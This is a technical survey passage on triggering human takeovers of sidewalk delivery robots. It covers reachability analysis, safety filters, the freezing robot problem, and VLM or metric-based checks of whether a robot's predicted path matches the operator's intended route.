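Stopping distance assumes that the robot can only brake, but it may also be able to swerve. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes every possible maneuver into account and computes the states from which a collision is unavoidable. A state $x$ includes the robot's position, heading and speed. Let $h(x)$ be positive if the robot is touching an obstacle in that state and negative if it is clear, with larger negative numbers for greater clearance. The value function is

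$$V(x) = \min_{u}\,\max_{\tau}\, h(x_\tau)$$

For each sequence of commands $u$, the maximum gives the worst moment of the resulting drive, and the minimum selects the drive whose worst moment is least bad. At least one maneuver avoids the collision if $V(x)$ is negative, and none does if it is positive.

If a robot drives straight at a wide wall and can only brake, its best maneuver is to brake fully, so $V$ is the stopping distance without the delay, $v^2/(2a)$, minus the gap. At 1.5 meters per second, $V$ turns positive when the gap falls below 1.125 meters.

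At higher speeds, a robot can swerve around a narrow obstacle in much less distance than it needs to brake. At 5.8 meters per second, the robot needs 16.8 meters to brake. To clear a pole 0.1 meters wide, it must move 0.35 meters sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², this takes 0.84 seconds, during which the robot travels 4.9 meters. At a distance of 10 meters, a test based on braking alone would therefore treat the crash as certain even though the robot could still steer around the pole.

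$V$ is hard to compute for a real vehicle. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, describe a car's state with six numbers. A table of $V$ with 50 values for each number would have more than 15 billion entries. They instead estimated $V$ with a neural network trained on over 300 recorded avoidance maneuvers by four drivers, expanded to 31 million samples.

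In their system a human drives and the machine helps with the steering. The final command is a weighted average,

$$u = \gamma u_m + (1-\gamma)u_d$$

where $u_m$ is the machine's steering, $u_d$ is the driver's, and $\gamma$ is the machine's weight. The weight rises as the car gets close to the states with no escape, unless the driver is already steering about as well as possible. Zhao and colleagues describe this as intervening only near those states, but their formula also sets a minimum for $\gamma$, so the machine always has some influence.

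Zhao and colleagues simulated drivers who responded poorly to an obstacle. The reachability method avoided a collision in 93.4 percent of runs, compared with 89.2 percent for a potential-field method, which assigns higher risk near obstacles. Both methods avoided every collision when the simulated drivers responded well. Zhao and colleagues then tested a full-size car on a closed road, with help starting only when a crash was nearly inevitable. One of the two drivers scraped the side of the obstacle with the potential-field method, while neither did with the reachability method. Two drivers are too few to show much about real crashes.

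$V$ shows whether any driver could still avoid the collision, but a takeover trigger must also account for whether the learned policy will. Jeong and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, compute a value for the policy itself by following its own commands instead of the best possible ones. Their value also counts not reaching the goal as a failure. Together, the two values would precisely define a useful takeover for collisions as one made when the policy is going to crash but a different driver could still prevent it.

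Jeong and Bajcsy tested their reachability value as a monitor in a simulated room with a narrow passage. They report that it caught about 90 percent of the runs that would have failed and raised false alarms in about 2 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. A monitor based on disagreement among five copies of the policy caught about 9 percent and raised false alarms in about 16 percent. However, the comparison may not be fair, because failures made up 42 percent of the runs for the reachability monitor and 22 percent for the disagreement monitor. On a harder problem, a robot arm whose state has 20 numbers, the reachability monitor caught only about half of the failures. The simulated room was also fixed and known in advance, while a sidewalk robot would have to estimate the value for obstacles it has just noticed.

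### Changing the command instead of calling a human

A safety filter sits between the policy and the wheels and alters unsafe commands. One common type uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may use up its clearance. If $s$ is the clearance beyond a safety margin, the rule is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \geq -\alpha s$$

where $\alpha$ sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose the margin is 0.5 meters and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. A robot driving at a wall may then go no faster than $0.5s$. At 1.5 meters per second, it starts to slow down 3.5 meters from the wall, and at 1.5 meters from the wall it may drive at only 0.5 meters per second. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command, so a safe command passes through unchanged.

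Robot builders can already add such a layer to Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. Its Collision Monitor slows or stops the robot when an obstacle comes too close. Open Navigation's *Enhanced Safety for Nav2 using 3Laws Supervisor* describes a commercial filter that steers the robot around obstacles and stops it only when necessary. The tutorial's setup sends the filter's commands to the Collision Monitor for a second check. The filter's vendor sponsored the tutorial, which reports no collision rates.

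Open Navigation warns that a filter can conflict with a controller that only follows a fixed path. After each deflection, the controller steers back toward the path and the obstacle, and the robot may end up stopping. The tutorial recommends a planner that also avoids obstacles. A human with a joystick does not cause this conflict, because their commands do not automatically steer the robot back to a path, so the same filter can also protect the robot during a takeover.

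ARMS, a system for robots that follow a person through clutter, shows how much success depends on combining the two controllers well. In *Adaptive Reinforcement and Model Predictive Control Switching for Safe Human-Robot Cooperative Navigation*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) blend the output of a learned policy with that of a filter that looks one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. A small network sets the blend from the clearance, the time to collision and three other measurements. It gives more weight to the filter in open space and to the learned policy in tight gaps, where the filter's rules may leave no permitted command. The table gives the share of successful runs in simulation, with 300 trials per scene. A run failed if the robot hit something, came too close to the person or lost them, so the failures include more than collisions.

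| Controller | Open corridor | Obstacles along the sides | Narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner looking ten steps ahead | 98.4% | 53.1% | 24.1% |
| Simple hand-written planner | 96.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Learned policy alone | 98.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| ARMS | 99.1% | 93.7% | 82.5% |

The filter raised the learned policy's success rate by 3.1 percentage points in the hardest scene, which could be chance with 300 trials. Two simpler ways of switching between the controllers succeeded in 72.1 and 78.3 percent of runs there, slightly worse than using no filter.

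The gain may be small partly because a single step covers so little distance. The filter limits the speed toward an obstacle to $(r-c)/0.05$, where $r$ is the distance to the obstacle and $c$ is the required clearance. At the robot's top speed of 1 meter per second, this has no effect until the robot is within 5 centimeters of the required clearance. But the robot brakes at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs half a meter to stop from that speed. There may therefore be no permitted command, in which case ARMS uses the learned policy's command. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to narrow passages and do not claim a safety guarantee.

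A takeover is unnecessary when a filter can make a small correction and the robot can continue to its goal. If the path would clip the back wheel of the bicycle at the street corner, the filter can shift the path by 20 centimeters, and the supervisor doesn't need to know. But if the policy takes the wrong crosswalk, a filter has nothing to correct. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a safety filter has no model of the task and depends on the original controller for progress. A human is still needed when the filter has stopped the robot and the policy keeps proposing the same blocked path. A trigger could detect this by measuring how long the filter has been overriding the policy.

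Some systems take over automatically. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes one that leaves a policy's command unchanged at low risk, corrects it at moderate risk, and hands control to a separate recovery policy at high risk. In simulation, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 58.7 to 29.0 percent in a medium maze and from 65.3 to 41.3 percent in a large one. The policies tested did not use cameras to steer.

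### Collision rates of camera-based policies with and without a filter

Collision tests could help camera-based policies the most. In a 60-run comparison in *MonoMPC* (2025), NoMaD collided in 81.6 percent of runs, even after extra training on similar scenes. The robot only had to avoid obstacles on the way to a visible goal straight ahead.

Kim and colleagues, who ran the box experiment described earlier, designed CARE to correct such policies without an extra sensor. A neural network estimates depth from the camera image, and the software converts the estimates into a top-down map of obstacle points. Each point pushes the path away with a force proportional to $1/d^3$, so an obstacle at half the distance pushes eight times as hard. CARE rotates the whole path in the direction of the push, up to a limit. If the new path requires a sharp turn, the robot turns on the spot before driving.

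Among the boxes, CARE raised the average distance before the first collision from 2.0 to 21.7 meters on the robot with the widest camera view. On the other two robots, the average rose from 1.4 to 4.6 meters and from 2.9 to 8.5 meters. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions in a separate corridor test to poor depth estimates and to obstacles outside the camera's view.

In another test, people stepped suddenly in front of the robot. NoMaD and another policy, ViNT, collided in 55 of 60 runs without CARE and in none of 60 with it. But the robots drove at no more than 0.2 meters per second. With the brakes assumed above, a robot at that speed stops within about 6 centimeters, so the result does not show that CARE would protect a pedestrian from a sidewalk robot driving seven times as fast.

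Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, train a network to correct the policy's commands without estimating depth while the robot is driving. They first run a control barrier filter in simulation, which provides the exact position of every obstacle. The network then learns to reproduce the filter's corrections from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the policy's command. The network takes 9.2 milliseconds per command on the robot's own computer.

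They tested the filter on ViNT and two other camera-based policies in three places, each with a moving person. The share of runs without a collision rose from 53.0 to 86.1 percent in simulation and from 43 to 79 percent on a real robot. But they trained a separate network for each place on a digital copy of that place, so the experiment does not show how well the filter works on an unfamiliar street.

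| Added layer | Test | Runs with a collision, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Simulation, 900 runs each | 47.0% → 13.9% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Real robot, 90 runs each | 57% → 21% |
| Kim and colleagues | Real robot, people stepping in, 60 runs each | 92% → 0% |

These are large improvements, but a robot that collides in one run out of five still needs supervision. Better perception alone would not solve the problem, because the simulated filter that was given the obstacles' exact positions still had collisions in 8.5 percent of runs. That filter used a person's position only if the person had recently been in the camera's view, and it estimated their velocity.

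Yoo and colleagues also measured how their filter's caution affects collisions and delays. The filter keeps an extra margin in case a person changes speed or direction. Removing this margin raised the share of simulated runs in which the robot hit the person from 10.8 to 15.3 percent, but lowered the share in which it ran out of time from 12.1 to 9.2 percent. With no filter, only 4.1 percent of runs timed out. The filter therefore turned some collisions into delays, which are usually less serious but may still require a human.

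### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, a cautious test can rule out every path. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a sidewalk 3 meters wide, and the test assumes they could walk in any direction at up to 1.5 meters per second. After $\tau$ seconds, they could be anywhere within $1.5\tau$ meters of where they started. After 0.43 seconds, the strip on each side that the person cannot reach is narrower than the robot, which is 0.6 meters wide, so any path that passes the person later than this fails the test. The robot then stops or, if the test is used as a takeover trigger, calls its supervisor for nearly every pedestrian.

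This is the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarizes two causes. The first, as in the example, is that the predictions are so uncertain that together they cover all the free space. Better predictions would shrink the circles.

The second cause remains even if the robot predicts everyone's path exactly. If three people walk toward the robot side by side and fill the sidewalk, a prediction that ignores the robot has them continue in a line, which leaves no gap. Pedestrians would usually move over, as they do for each other, but the robot can plan for this only if its model includes cooperation. Including cooperation adds a risk, though, because a person looking at a phone may not move.

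A robot can also avoid the places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks out a zone in which the robot could get stuck or be in the way, and steers the robot around that zone before it gets there. The paper reports that the robot froze over 80 percent less often than with earlier methods in challenging scenes. This method needs room to go around, which a narrow sidewalk may not offer.

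ARMS responds to freezing by giving the learned policy more control when the filter has no acceptable action left. This keeps the robot moving, but it removes the filter's protection when the robot is closest to obstacles. On a supervised robot, stopping and calling the human may be better at that point, since a stationary robot usually gives them time to look around.

Ordinary sidewalks may not often require such measures. The SCAND dataset contains 8.7 hours of human operators driving robots on a busy university campus in Texas. When researchers replayed it to a standard geometric planner with no model of social behavior, the planned path stayed within a meter of the human's path in just over 80 percent of scenarios. In roughly 5 percent, the geometric planners tested strayed by more than 3 meters, often because the situation called for social reasoning. But the people in a recording cannot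 react to the planner's choices, so the test does not measure how often a real robot would have frozen.

The same researchers trained a policy to imitate the human operators. It matched the human paths better than the geometric planner did on SCAND, but much worse in new scenes. They therefore built a robot that uses the geometric planner by default and switches to the learned policy when a classifier predicts that the planner will do badly. A robot with a supervisor could use such a classifier to call the human instead.

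## Comparing the robot's path with the path the human wanted

Collision tests cannot detect a wrong turn, so AURA's compliance trigger compares the predicted trajectory with a reference path, which is the one the human wanted. Ma and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large VLM that anyone can download, for this comparison.

### The judge and its prompt

For each check, the software prepares one camera image showing the predicted trajectory and another showing the path a human operator drove from the same spot. In both, a green line marks the path, white polygons mark the robot's footprint along it, and red points with timestamps show when the robot would reach each position. The software then prompts the model to output YES if the operator should take over and NO if not.

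The prompt allows the two paths to differ in length, timing and end point. It also allows small differences in shape if the overall route is the same. A wrong turn or a different branch requires a takeover. In the street-corner example, the path over the crosswalk should get a YES, and the wide swing around the bicycle should get a NO.

Under the prompt's other rules, the model should also answer YES, regardless of what the human wanted, if the path overlaps an obstacle, enters a building or a road, passes too close to something, turns abruptly or is too fast. A YES therefore does not show whether the path was dangerous or just went the wrong way. A wrong turn calls for a new instruction, while a critical safety violation calls for full manual control, and if the pixel test has not fired, AURA has no basis for choosing between them. Asking the model two separate questions would solve this.

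The two triggers also share some errors. Both use the same camera image and path projection, so both can miss the same obstacle on a wheelchair ramp, where the software draws the path in the wrong place. The rule about roads could cause its own false alarms at crosswalks, where the robot has to enter the road to follow the human's route.

Ma and colleagues want the judge to call for a takeover when the robot stands still although the human wants it to move, but the prompt contains no such rule. The prompt treats a stopped robot as free of collision risk, so only the comparison with the reference path can reveal a needless stop. But the prompt also allows the two paths to differ in length and end point, and a stopped robot's path has zero length, so a model that follows the prompt literally could answer NO.

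FOX Business' *SEE IT* reports that a train in Miami destroyed a stopped Coco robot in January 2026. A witness said the robot had been stuck on the tracks for about 15 minutes. Coco blamed a hardware failure. Even a good comparison of paths might not detect such a failure, because the policy can keep proposing a sensible path that the broken robot cannot drive. A trigger for stuck robots should therefore also compare the predicted path with how far the robot moves.

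Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, tested the same model on a related task. They drew several paths as colored dots on an image of a simulated home and asked which one matched a description, such as staying away from the window. The model chose correctly in 71.4 percent of 126 navigation problems. It did worse when it scored each path in a separate query, probably because its scores were inconsistent between queries. AURA's judge receives the paths in separate images but in the same query, so it can compare them. Its task also seems easier, since a wrong turn usually looks very different from the right one. However, the models in Wu's tests often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, so AURA's judge may miss a robot that has stopped short.

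Newer models may be much better judges. *EgoPathBench* (2026) compares models with humans on 50 questions about choosing paths from a robot's point of view. Humans scored 54.2, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.7, and Qwen 3.6, a later model from the same family as AURA's judge, scored 15.6. These questions do not involve comparing a prediction with a reference, but the gap between the two models suggests the choice of model matters a lot.

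### On a live street, there is no recorded path

AURA's test uses the path the human took over the next few seconds as its reference. Software can look up that path in a recording, but on a live street the policy is driving, so the human's future path does not exist. If the human were driving, no trigger would be needed. The test that Ma and colleagues describe therefore works only on recordings unless something else replaces the recorded path.

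The recorded path also reflects events that happened after the policy made its prediction. If a child runs onto the sidewalk two seconds later, the human's path includes the swerve. The judge may then flag the policy's path as a deviation, even though the policy had no information about the child when it made the prediction.

**A drawn path** is the closest substitute. It shows the route but not how fast the robot should move or where it should wait. It can also be inaccurate. Taki, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *MRReP*, asked 16 people to copy a path taped to the floor by drawing it on a map with a mouse. They counted a point on the drawn line as correct if a robot centered there would touch the tape. The median share of correct points was 97 percent for a straight path and 66 percent for a path with several 45-degree turns. When the same people used a mixed-reality headset to draw on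 the floor itself, the median was 100 percent for both paths.

An AURA operator draws on the camera image instead of a map, which causes a different error. Suppose the camera is 0.6 meters high and has a focal length of 500 pixels. Ground 5 meters away then appears 60 pixels below the horizon, and ground 6 meters away appears 50 pixels below it. If the operator draws a turn at 5 meters 10 pixels too high, the robot is told to turn a meter late. A 10-pixel error sideways moves the line by only 10 centimeters. For a turn at 10 meters, drawing 10 pixels too high moves it to 15 meters.

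Ma and colleagues avoided these errors in their training data by projecting the recorded human path into the image and using it as the drawing. A compliance threshold that works on such perfect drawings would probably be too strict for real ones.

**An arrow** gives a heading and a speed for the next moment. Ma and colleagues compute their training arrows from the first $N$ points $p_i$ of the recorded path, with $f$ points per second:

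$$v_{\text{avg}} = \frac{f}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(p_{i+1}-p_i) = \frac{f\,(p_N-p_1)}{N-1}$$

All the points between the first and the last cancel out, so a straight path and one that swings around a person and returns to the same line can produce the same arrow. The arrow also contains no information about what the robot should do after $p_N$.

**A planned route** shows which branch to take but little else. For example, the driving dataset *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives each car a command to go straight, left or right, which leaves out speed and small maneuvers around obstacles. A more detailed route allows a stricter test. *DA-Nav* (2026) counts a deviation when the robot is more than a set distance, such as 0.35 meters, to the side of its route. But a robot 0.6 meters wide has to move farther than that to get around a person standing on the route.

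**Text** specifies the path least precisely. "Go past the café and stop by the bench" does not specify which side of the café's tables to pass, or which bench to stop by. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these directional and docking ambiguity. They had VLMs rate navigation instructions, giving lower scores to more ambiguous ones. On directional ambiguity, instructions from failed runs averaged 51.7 and those from successful runs 77.3. On docking ambiguity, instructions from failed runs scored 17.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity causes failures, although harder routes could also be harder to describe. The more basic problem for a trigger is that several paths comply with the same sentence, so comparing the robot's path with any one of them can produce a false alarm.

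A model can also draw the missing reference path. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a VLM uses an instruction and the first camera image to draw a path for a robot arm's gripper. Software then scores each proposed movement by its distance from the nearest part of that path, which takes less than a millisecond. This score would have a serious flaw on a sidewalk, because a robot that stopped on the path or reversed along it would get a perfect score.

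### Measuring the difference between two paths

With a reference path available, a designer can replace the VLM with a formula. Let $\hat p_k$ be the predicted position at step $k$ and $p_k$ the reference position at the same time, for $K$ steps. The mean and final displacement are

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat p_k-p_k\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert \hat p_K-p_K\rVert$$

Both can miss a wrong direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CityWalker*, show a path that stays closer to the reference than another path but heads the wrong way. They therefore measure the difference in heading at each step,

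$$\theta_k = \arccos\frac{\hat a_k\cdot a_k}{\lVert \hat a_k\rVert\,\lVert a_k\rVert}$$

where $\hat a_k$ and $a_k$ are the predicted and reference movements during step $k$. They use the largest $\theta_k$ along the path, because many small errors can hide a large one in the average. This measure is noisy at low speed. If the robot moves 5 centimeters in a step, a sideways error of 5 centimeters changes the heading by 45 degrees. *CityWalker* and its successor *Stereo4DWalker* (2025) therefore report displacement as well.

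Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares paths driven at different speeds. It pairs the points of the reference $R$ with those of the prediction $Q$ in order, start with start and end with end, and one point may have several partners. Of all such pairings $W$, it takes the one with the smallest total distance:

$$\text{DTW}(R,Q)=\min_{W}\sum_{(i,j)\in W}\lVert r_i-q_j\rVert$$

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, turn the DTW distance into a score between 0 and 1, $\exp(-\text{DTW}/(|R|\,d_{th}))$, where $|R|$ is the number of reference points and $d_{th}$ is the distance from the goal that counts as arriving. They asked people to imagine telling a robot to take a given path, then choose which of several paths they would prefer it to take. The DTW score agreed with the human ranking better than the average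 deviation did in 254 sets of paths, and worse in 12. But the paths ran over a random grid without pedestrians or obstacles, so a robot never had a good reason to leave the reference path.

**Two deviations compared.** Suppose the robot drives at about 1.25 meters per second, and the software compares positions once per second for four seconds.

In the first case, a pedestrian is standing 3 meters ahead in the middle of a wide sidewalk. The human passed on the left, and the policy's proposed path passes on the right. Both paths are safe, and each swings 0.9 meters to the side. At the four checks, they are 0.6, 1.8, 1.8 and 0.6 meters apart, an average of 1.2 meters.

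In the second case, the sidewalk forks 1 meter ahead. The human takes the branch 30 degrees to the right, and the policy goes straight. At a distance $s$ past the fork, the paths are $2s\sin 15°$ apart, which gives 0.13, 0.78, 1.42 and 2.07 meters. The average is 1.1 meters, so by this measure the wrong fork is a smaller deviation than the safe detour.

The table also includes a robot that follows the reference path at only 0.75 meters per second and one that stops for no reason. The reference path is straight for both.

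| Measure | Other side of pedestrian | Wrong fork | Right path, slower | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement after 1 s | 0.6 m | 0.13 m | 0.5 m | 1.25 m |
| Mean displacement | 1.2 m | 1.1 m | 1.25 m | 3.1 m |
| Final displacement | 0.6 m | 2.1 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Largest heading difference | 53° | 30° | 0° | undefined |
| DTW per reference point | 0.96 m | 0.88 m | 0.75 m | 2.5 m |

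After one second, the wrong fork is hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction error. The gap is 0.13 meters, while AURA's predictions are on average 0.15 to 0.27 meters from the human's position, depending on the type of instruction. At two seconds, the gap is 0.78 meters, only a little more than AURA's average error of 0.47 to 0.67 meters.

Comparing the far ends of the paths distinguishes the fork from the detour, but not from slow driving. DTW only partly corrects for slow driving, because a slower robot covers less ground in four seconds and DTW still pairs the end of its short path with the end of the longer one. Letting the last predicted point pair with any point of the reference would make the slow path score much better. It would also improve the score of the needless stop, because every point of a stopped robot's path could pair with the start of the reference at zero distance.

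Any ordinary distance measure can easily detect the needless stop. A simple check on how far the predicted path extends could therefore cover the gap in AURA's prompt, but it would also trigger when the robot is rightly waiting for someone to pass.

**Allowing more than one good path.** Xu and colleagues address the detour problem by using several references. For each driving scene, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. A prediction receives a path's full rating $s$ if it is close enough to that path, and less if it is farther away:

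$$s\times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances along and across the path, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. The tolerance along the path is four times the tolerance across it, so the score penalizes errors in speed less than errors in direction. Both tolerances grow with speed and with time into the future. For a vehicle slower than 1.4 meters per second, the tolerances after three seconds are 2 meters along the path and 0.5 meters across it. The final score uses the best match among the three paths and cannot fall below 4.

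These numbers come from cars, but they sort the four cases well. After three seconds, the slow robot is 1.5 meters behind, which is within the tolerance. The stopped robot is 3.75 meters behind and the robot on the wrong fork is about 1.4 meters to the side, so both are outside it. The detour is also outside the tolerance if the human's path is the only reference, but it gets the full score if an expert has approved a path on that side of the pedestrian.

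Across 19 driving models, scores from this method agreed only weakly with ordinary mean displacement. One model was among the best on displacement but worse than most on the experts' ratings. The method still does not solve the problem of the missing reference, because a supervisor on a live street has no time to approve three paths. The experts rated recorded scenes without time pressure.

### Outdated instructions

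A substitute reference that is right when the human gives it can be wrong a few seconds later. Suppose the operator draws a right turn at the street corner, and the robot completes it three seconds later. Following the old line on the screen would now mean turning right a second time. If the software still compares new predictions with that line, the trigger fires even though the policy correctly predicts a straight path along the new street.

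An arrow goes out of date even faster. An operator may use one to steer the robot around a person, 20 degrees to the left of its original path. Once the robot has passed the person, the policy steers it 20 degrees to the right of that path to return to it. The robot's heading now differs from the arrow by 40 degrees, although the robot is doing what the operator wanted.

For drawn paths, the software can convert the line into positions on the ground and update them as the robot moves. If the robot has moved by $d$ and turned by an angle $\varphi$, a point at $p$ is now at

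$$p' = R(-\varphi)\,(p-d)$$

relative to the robot, where $R(-\varphi)$ is a rotation by $-\varphi$. The software can then drop the part of the line that the robot has already passed. The result depends on how well the robot measures its own motion. An error of 5 degrees in $\varphi$ shifts a point 5 meters ahead by 0.44 meters to the side.

Even an up-to-date line can become wrong if a van parks on it. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that when an operator sets waypoints and the vehicle plans its own path along them, that path can deviate from the waypoints because the vehicle has to account for its surroundings. The trigger has to tolerate such a detour, as with the line drawn through the bicycle.

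AURA limits the harm from old instructions by letting each one expire after a maximum time $t^*$. Ma and colleagues found that in a version of the policy that could not properly relate the instruction to the scene, a four-second-old instruction gave worse predictions than no instruction. If $t^*$ is too long, old instructions also cause a trigger to raise false alarms, but if it is too short, the trigger has no reference left when the robot reaches the fork. It may be better to let a drawn path expire once the robot reaches the end of it, with the time limit as a backup.

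The judge's answer can also go out of date. *TIC-VLA* (2026) notes that a large VLM responds so slowly that its output may no longer match what the robot sees. AURA makes a new prediction every 0.2 seconds, so a YES that arrives a second late may refer to a path that the policy has already replaced. Holding the robot until the answer arrives would avoid this but make it stop and start repeatedly. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a controller that keeps driving while it waits. Once the VLM's output is more than 1.8 seconds old, the controller discards it and uses geometry alone until new output arrives. At 1.25 meters per second, a robot travels 2.25 meters in 1.8 seconds, far enough to enter the wrong branch.

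Tests on recordings do not include false alarms from outdated instructions, because every frame has a fresh reference path. The results for AURA's judge, covered in a later section, may therefore be better than a live system would achieve.

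## Judging compliance from the instruction alone

A typed instruction such as "turn right at the corner and stop by the bench" doesn't give the robot an exact path, so a compliance check has to compare the proposed action with the words. Researchers have mostly studied such checks in vision-and-language navigation (VLN), where a simulated agent follows written directions through scans of real buildings. In a standard benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R), the agent chooses one of the available directions at each step, and a run succeeds if the agent stops within 3 meters of the goal. The success rates below come from buildings not in the training data.

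### Asking questions about an action

In *DV-VLN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model can check the agent's next move before the agent makes it. A captioning model first describes the view in each direction, and the language model proposes a move four times. If the four proposals agree, the agent makes the move without a check. Otherwise, each proposal goes through two tests. For example, one proposal might be to go right, toward a café, when the instruction is "turn right at the café".

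- In the true-false test, the model answers four times whether going right is the correct next step.
- In the masked-word test, the software hides a landmark, leaving "turn right at the ___". The model assumes that the agent goes right and guesses the missing word, again four times.

The score is the number of "true" answers plus the number of correct guesses, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest score. In one example from the paper, the correct move scored 7 out of 8 and a wrong one scored 1.

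The masked-word test hides only landmarks and rooms, so it does not check the word "right". The model also has descriptions of all other views while it guesses, so it could pick up "café" from a direction the agent is not taking.

The agent succeeded in 52 percent of runs on R2R, about 29 percent on RxR, which has longer routes, and about 30 percent on REVERIE, which gives only a high-level goal. Li and colleagues used a smaller set of 90 runs to separate the effects of the two tests. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of these runs when it chose among proposals by majority vote, 42 percent with the true-false test, 44 percent with the masked-word test, and 52 percent with both tests. Differences of a few points in this set may be chance. With a single proposal, there is nothing for the tests to choose between, yet the agent succeeded in 43 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent without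 sampling or tests.

The paper doesn't report running times. With four different proposals and one hidden word, each step needs 32 answers from the language model, which is a lot for a robot that makes a new prediction every 0.2 seconds.

### Scoring all the options at once

*VerNav* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay by not having the model write anything. The software prepares a yes-or-no question for each possible action, changing only the action named. A small language model processes the questions together, and the software scores each action by how strongly the model favors "Yes" as the first word of its answer. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

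A model without special training succeeded in 0.38 percent of R2R runs this way. After training on pairs of better and worse actions, it succeeded in 37.3 percent, and after further training on whole routes, in 39.6 percent. Each decision took 0.08 seconds. NavCoT, an earlier system that writes out its reasoning, took 0.98 seconds per decision and had about the same success rate.

Some decisions are harder, so VerNav also measures how evenly the scores are spread. It converts the scores into probabilities $p(a)$ for the $n$ possible actions and computes the normalized entropy,

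$$u = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

The uncertainty $u$ is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely. With three actions, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.36, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.98. If $u$ is above a threshold, a much larger model writes a short summary of the situation, and the small model scores the actions again. In a sample of runs, the summaries raised the success rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. They also raised the average decision time to 0.294 seconds. The times with and without summaries both exclude image captioning.

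This uncertainty measure could be used to call a human instead of a larger model, and it was higher in failed runs than in successful ones. But it only compares the options with each other. Scores of 3, 1 and 1 produce the same $u$ as scores of −3, −5 and −5, although the model rates every option much lower in the second case. $u$ can therefore stay low even when every path is wrong. It is also undefined for a policy that proposes only one path, because $\log 1$ is zero. A trigger for such a policy would have to use the score of the path itself.

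### Drawing the path the words describe

In the robot-arm system of Zhang and Shah, described in the previous section, a VLM first names the object the instruction is about, and a detector finds it in the image. The VLM then draws the path the gripper should take. The policy proposes five short movements at a time, and the robot makes the one closest to the drawn path. Over 1,160 runs, choosing movements this way raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 on real robots. The system uses the VLM only at the start of the task, so comparing movements with the path causes almost no delay.

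A robot arm works in one scene, so a single drawing can serve for the whole task. Zhang and Shah expect problems in scenes that change quickly. A sidewalk robot leaves the area shown in its first image within seconds, so it would need a new drawing at nearly every corner.

The drawn path also has to be correct. In *Sleep Walk*, Rawal, Ravva and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs to draw paths through 2,472 computer-generated scenes, with nine instructions per scene. One of the three, GPT-5-mini, also graded every path from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table shows the average grades divided by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.20.

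| Criterion | GPT-5-mini | Gemini Robotics ER-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Right start | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Direct route | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Right goal | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The paths mostly avoided obstacles but often ended in the wrong place, and Qwen3-VL received nearly the lowest grade every time for reaching the goal. This combination is bad for a compliance trigger because if the VLM draws an obstacle-free path to the wrong door, the trigger raises a false alarm when the robot heads for the right one. The grades are uncertain, however, because GPT-5-mini came first in a test that it graded itself, and Rawal and colleagues did not compare its grades with human ones.

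*NaviTrace* (2025) is closer to the sidewalk problem. It contains 1,000 situations, each with a real photograph, an instruction, and separate correct paths for a person, a legged robot, a wheeled robot and a bicycle. "Go to the entrance" may mean taking the stairs for a legged robot and the ramp for a wheeled one, so a VLM that draws the reference path needs the robot type as an input.

A judge that receives an image with the path already drawn on it has an easier task, but it still has to follow the line. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested this on 6,192 pictures of a line with colored markers. Models had to list the markers in order along the line. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole list right in 82 percent of the pictures and GPT-5.4 in 78 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 13 percent and Qwen3-VL 32B in 8 percent. The errors were concentrated where the line crossed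 itself, which a path for the next four seconds seldom does. Other lines nearby also caused errors, and a sidewalk has many such lines, including curbs, cracks and painted markings.

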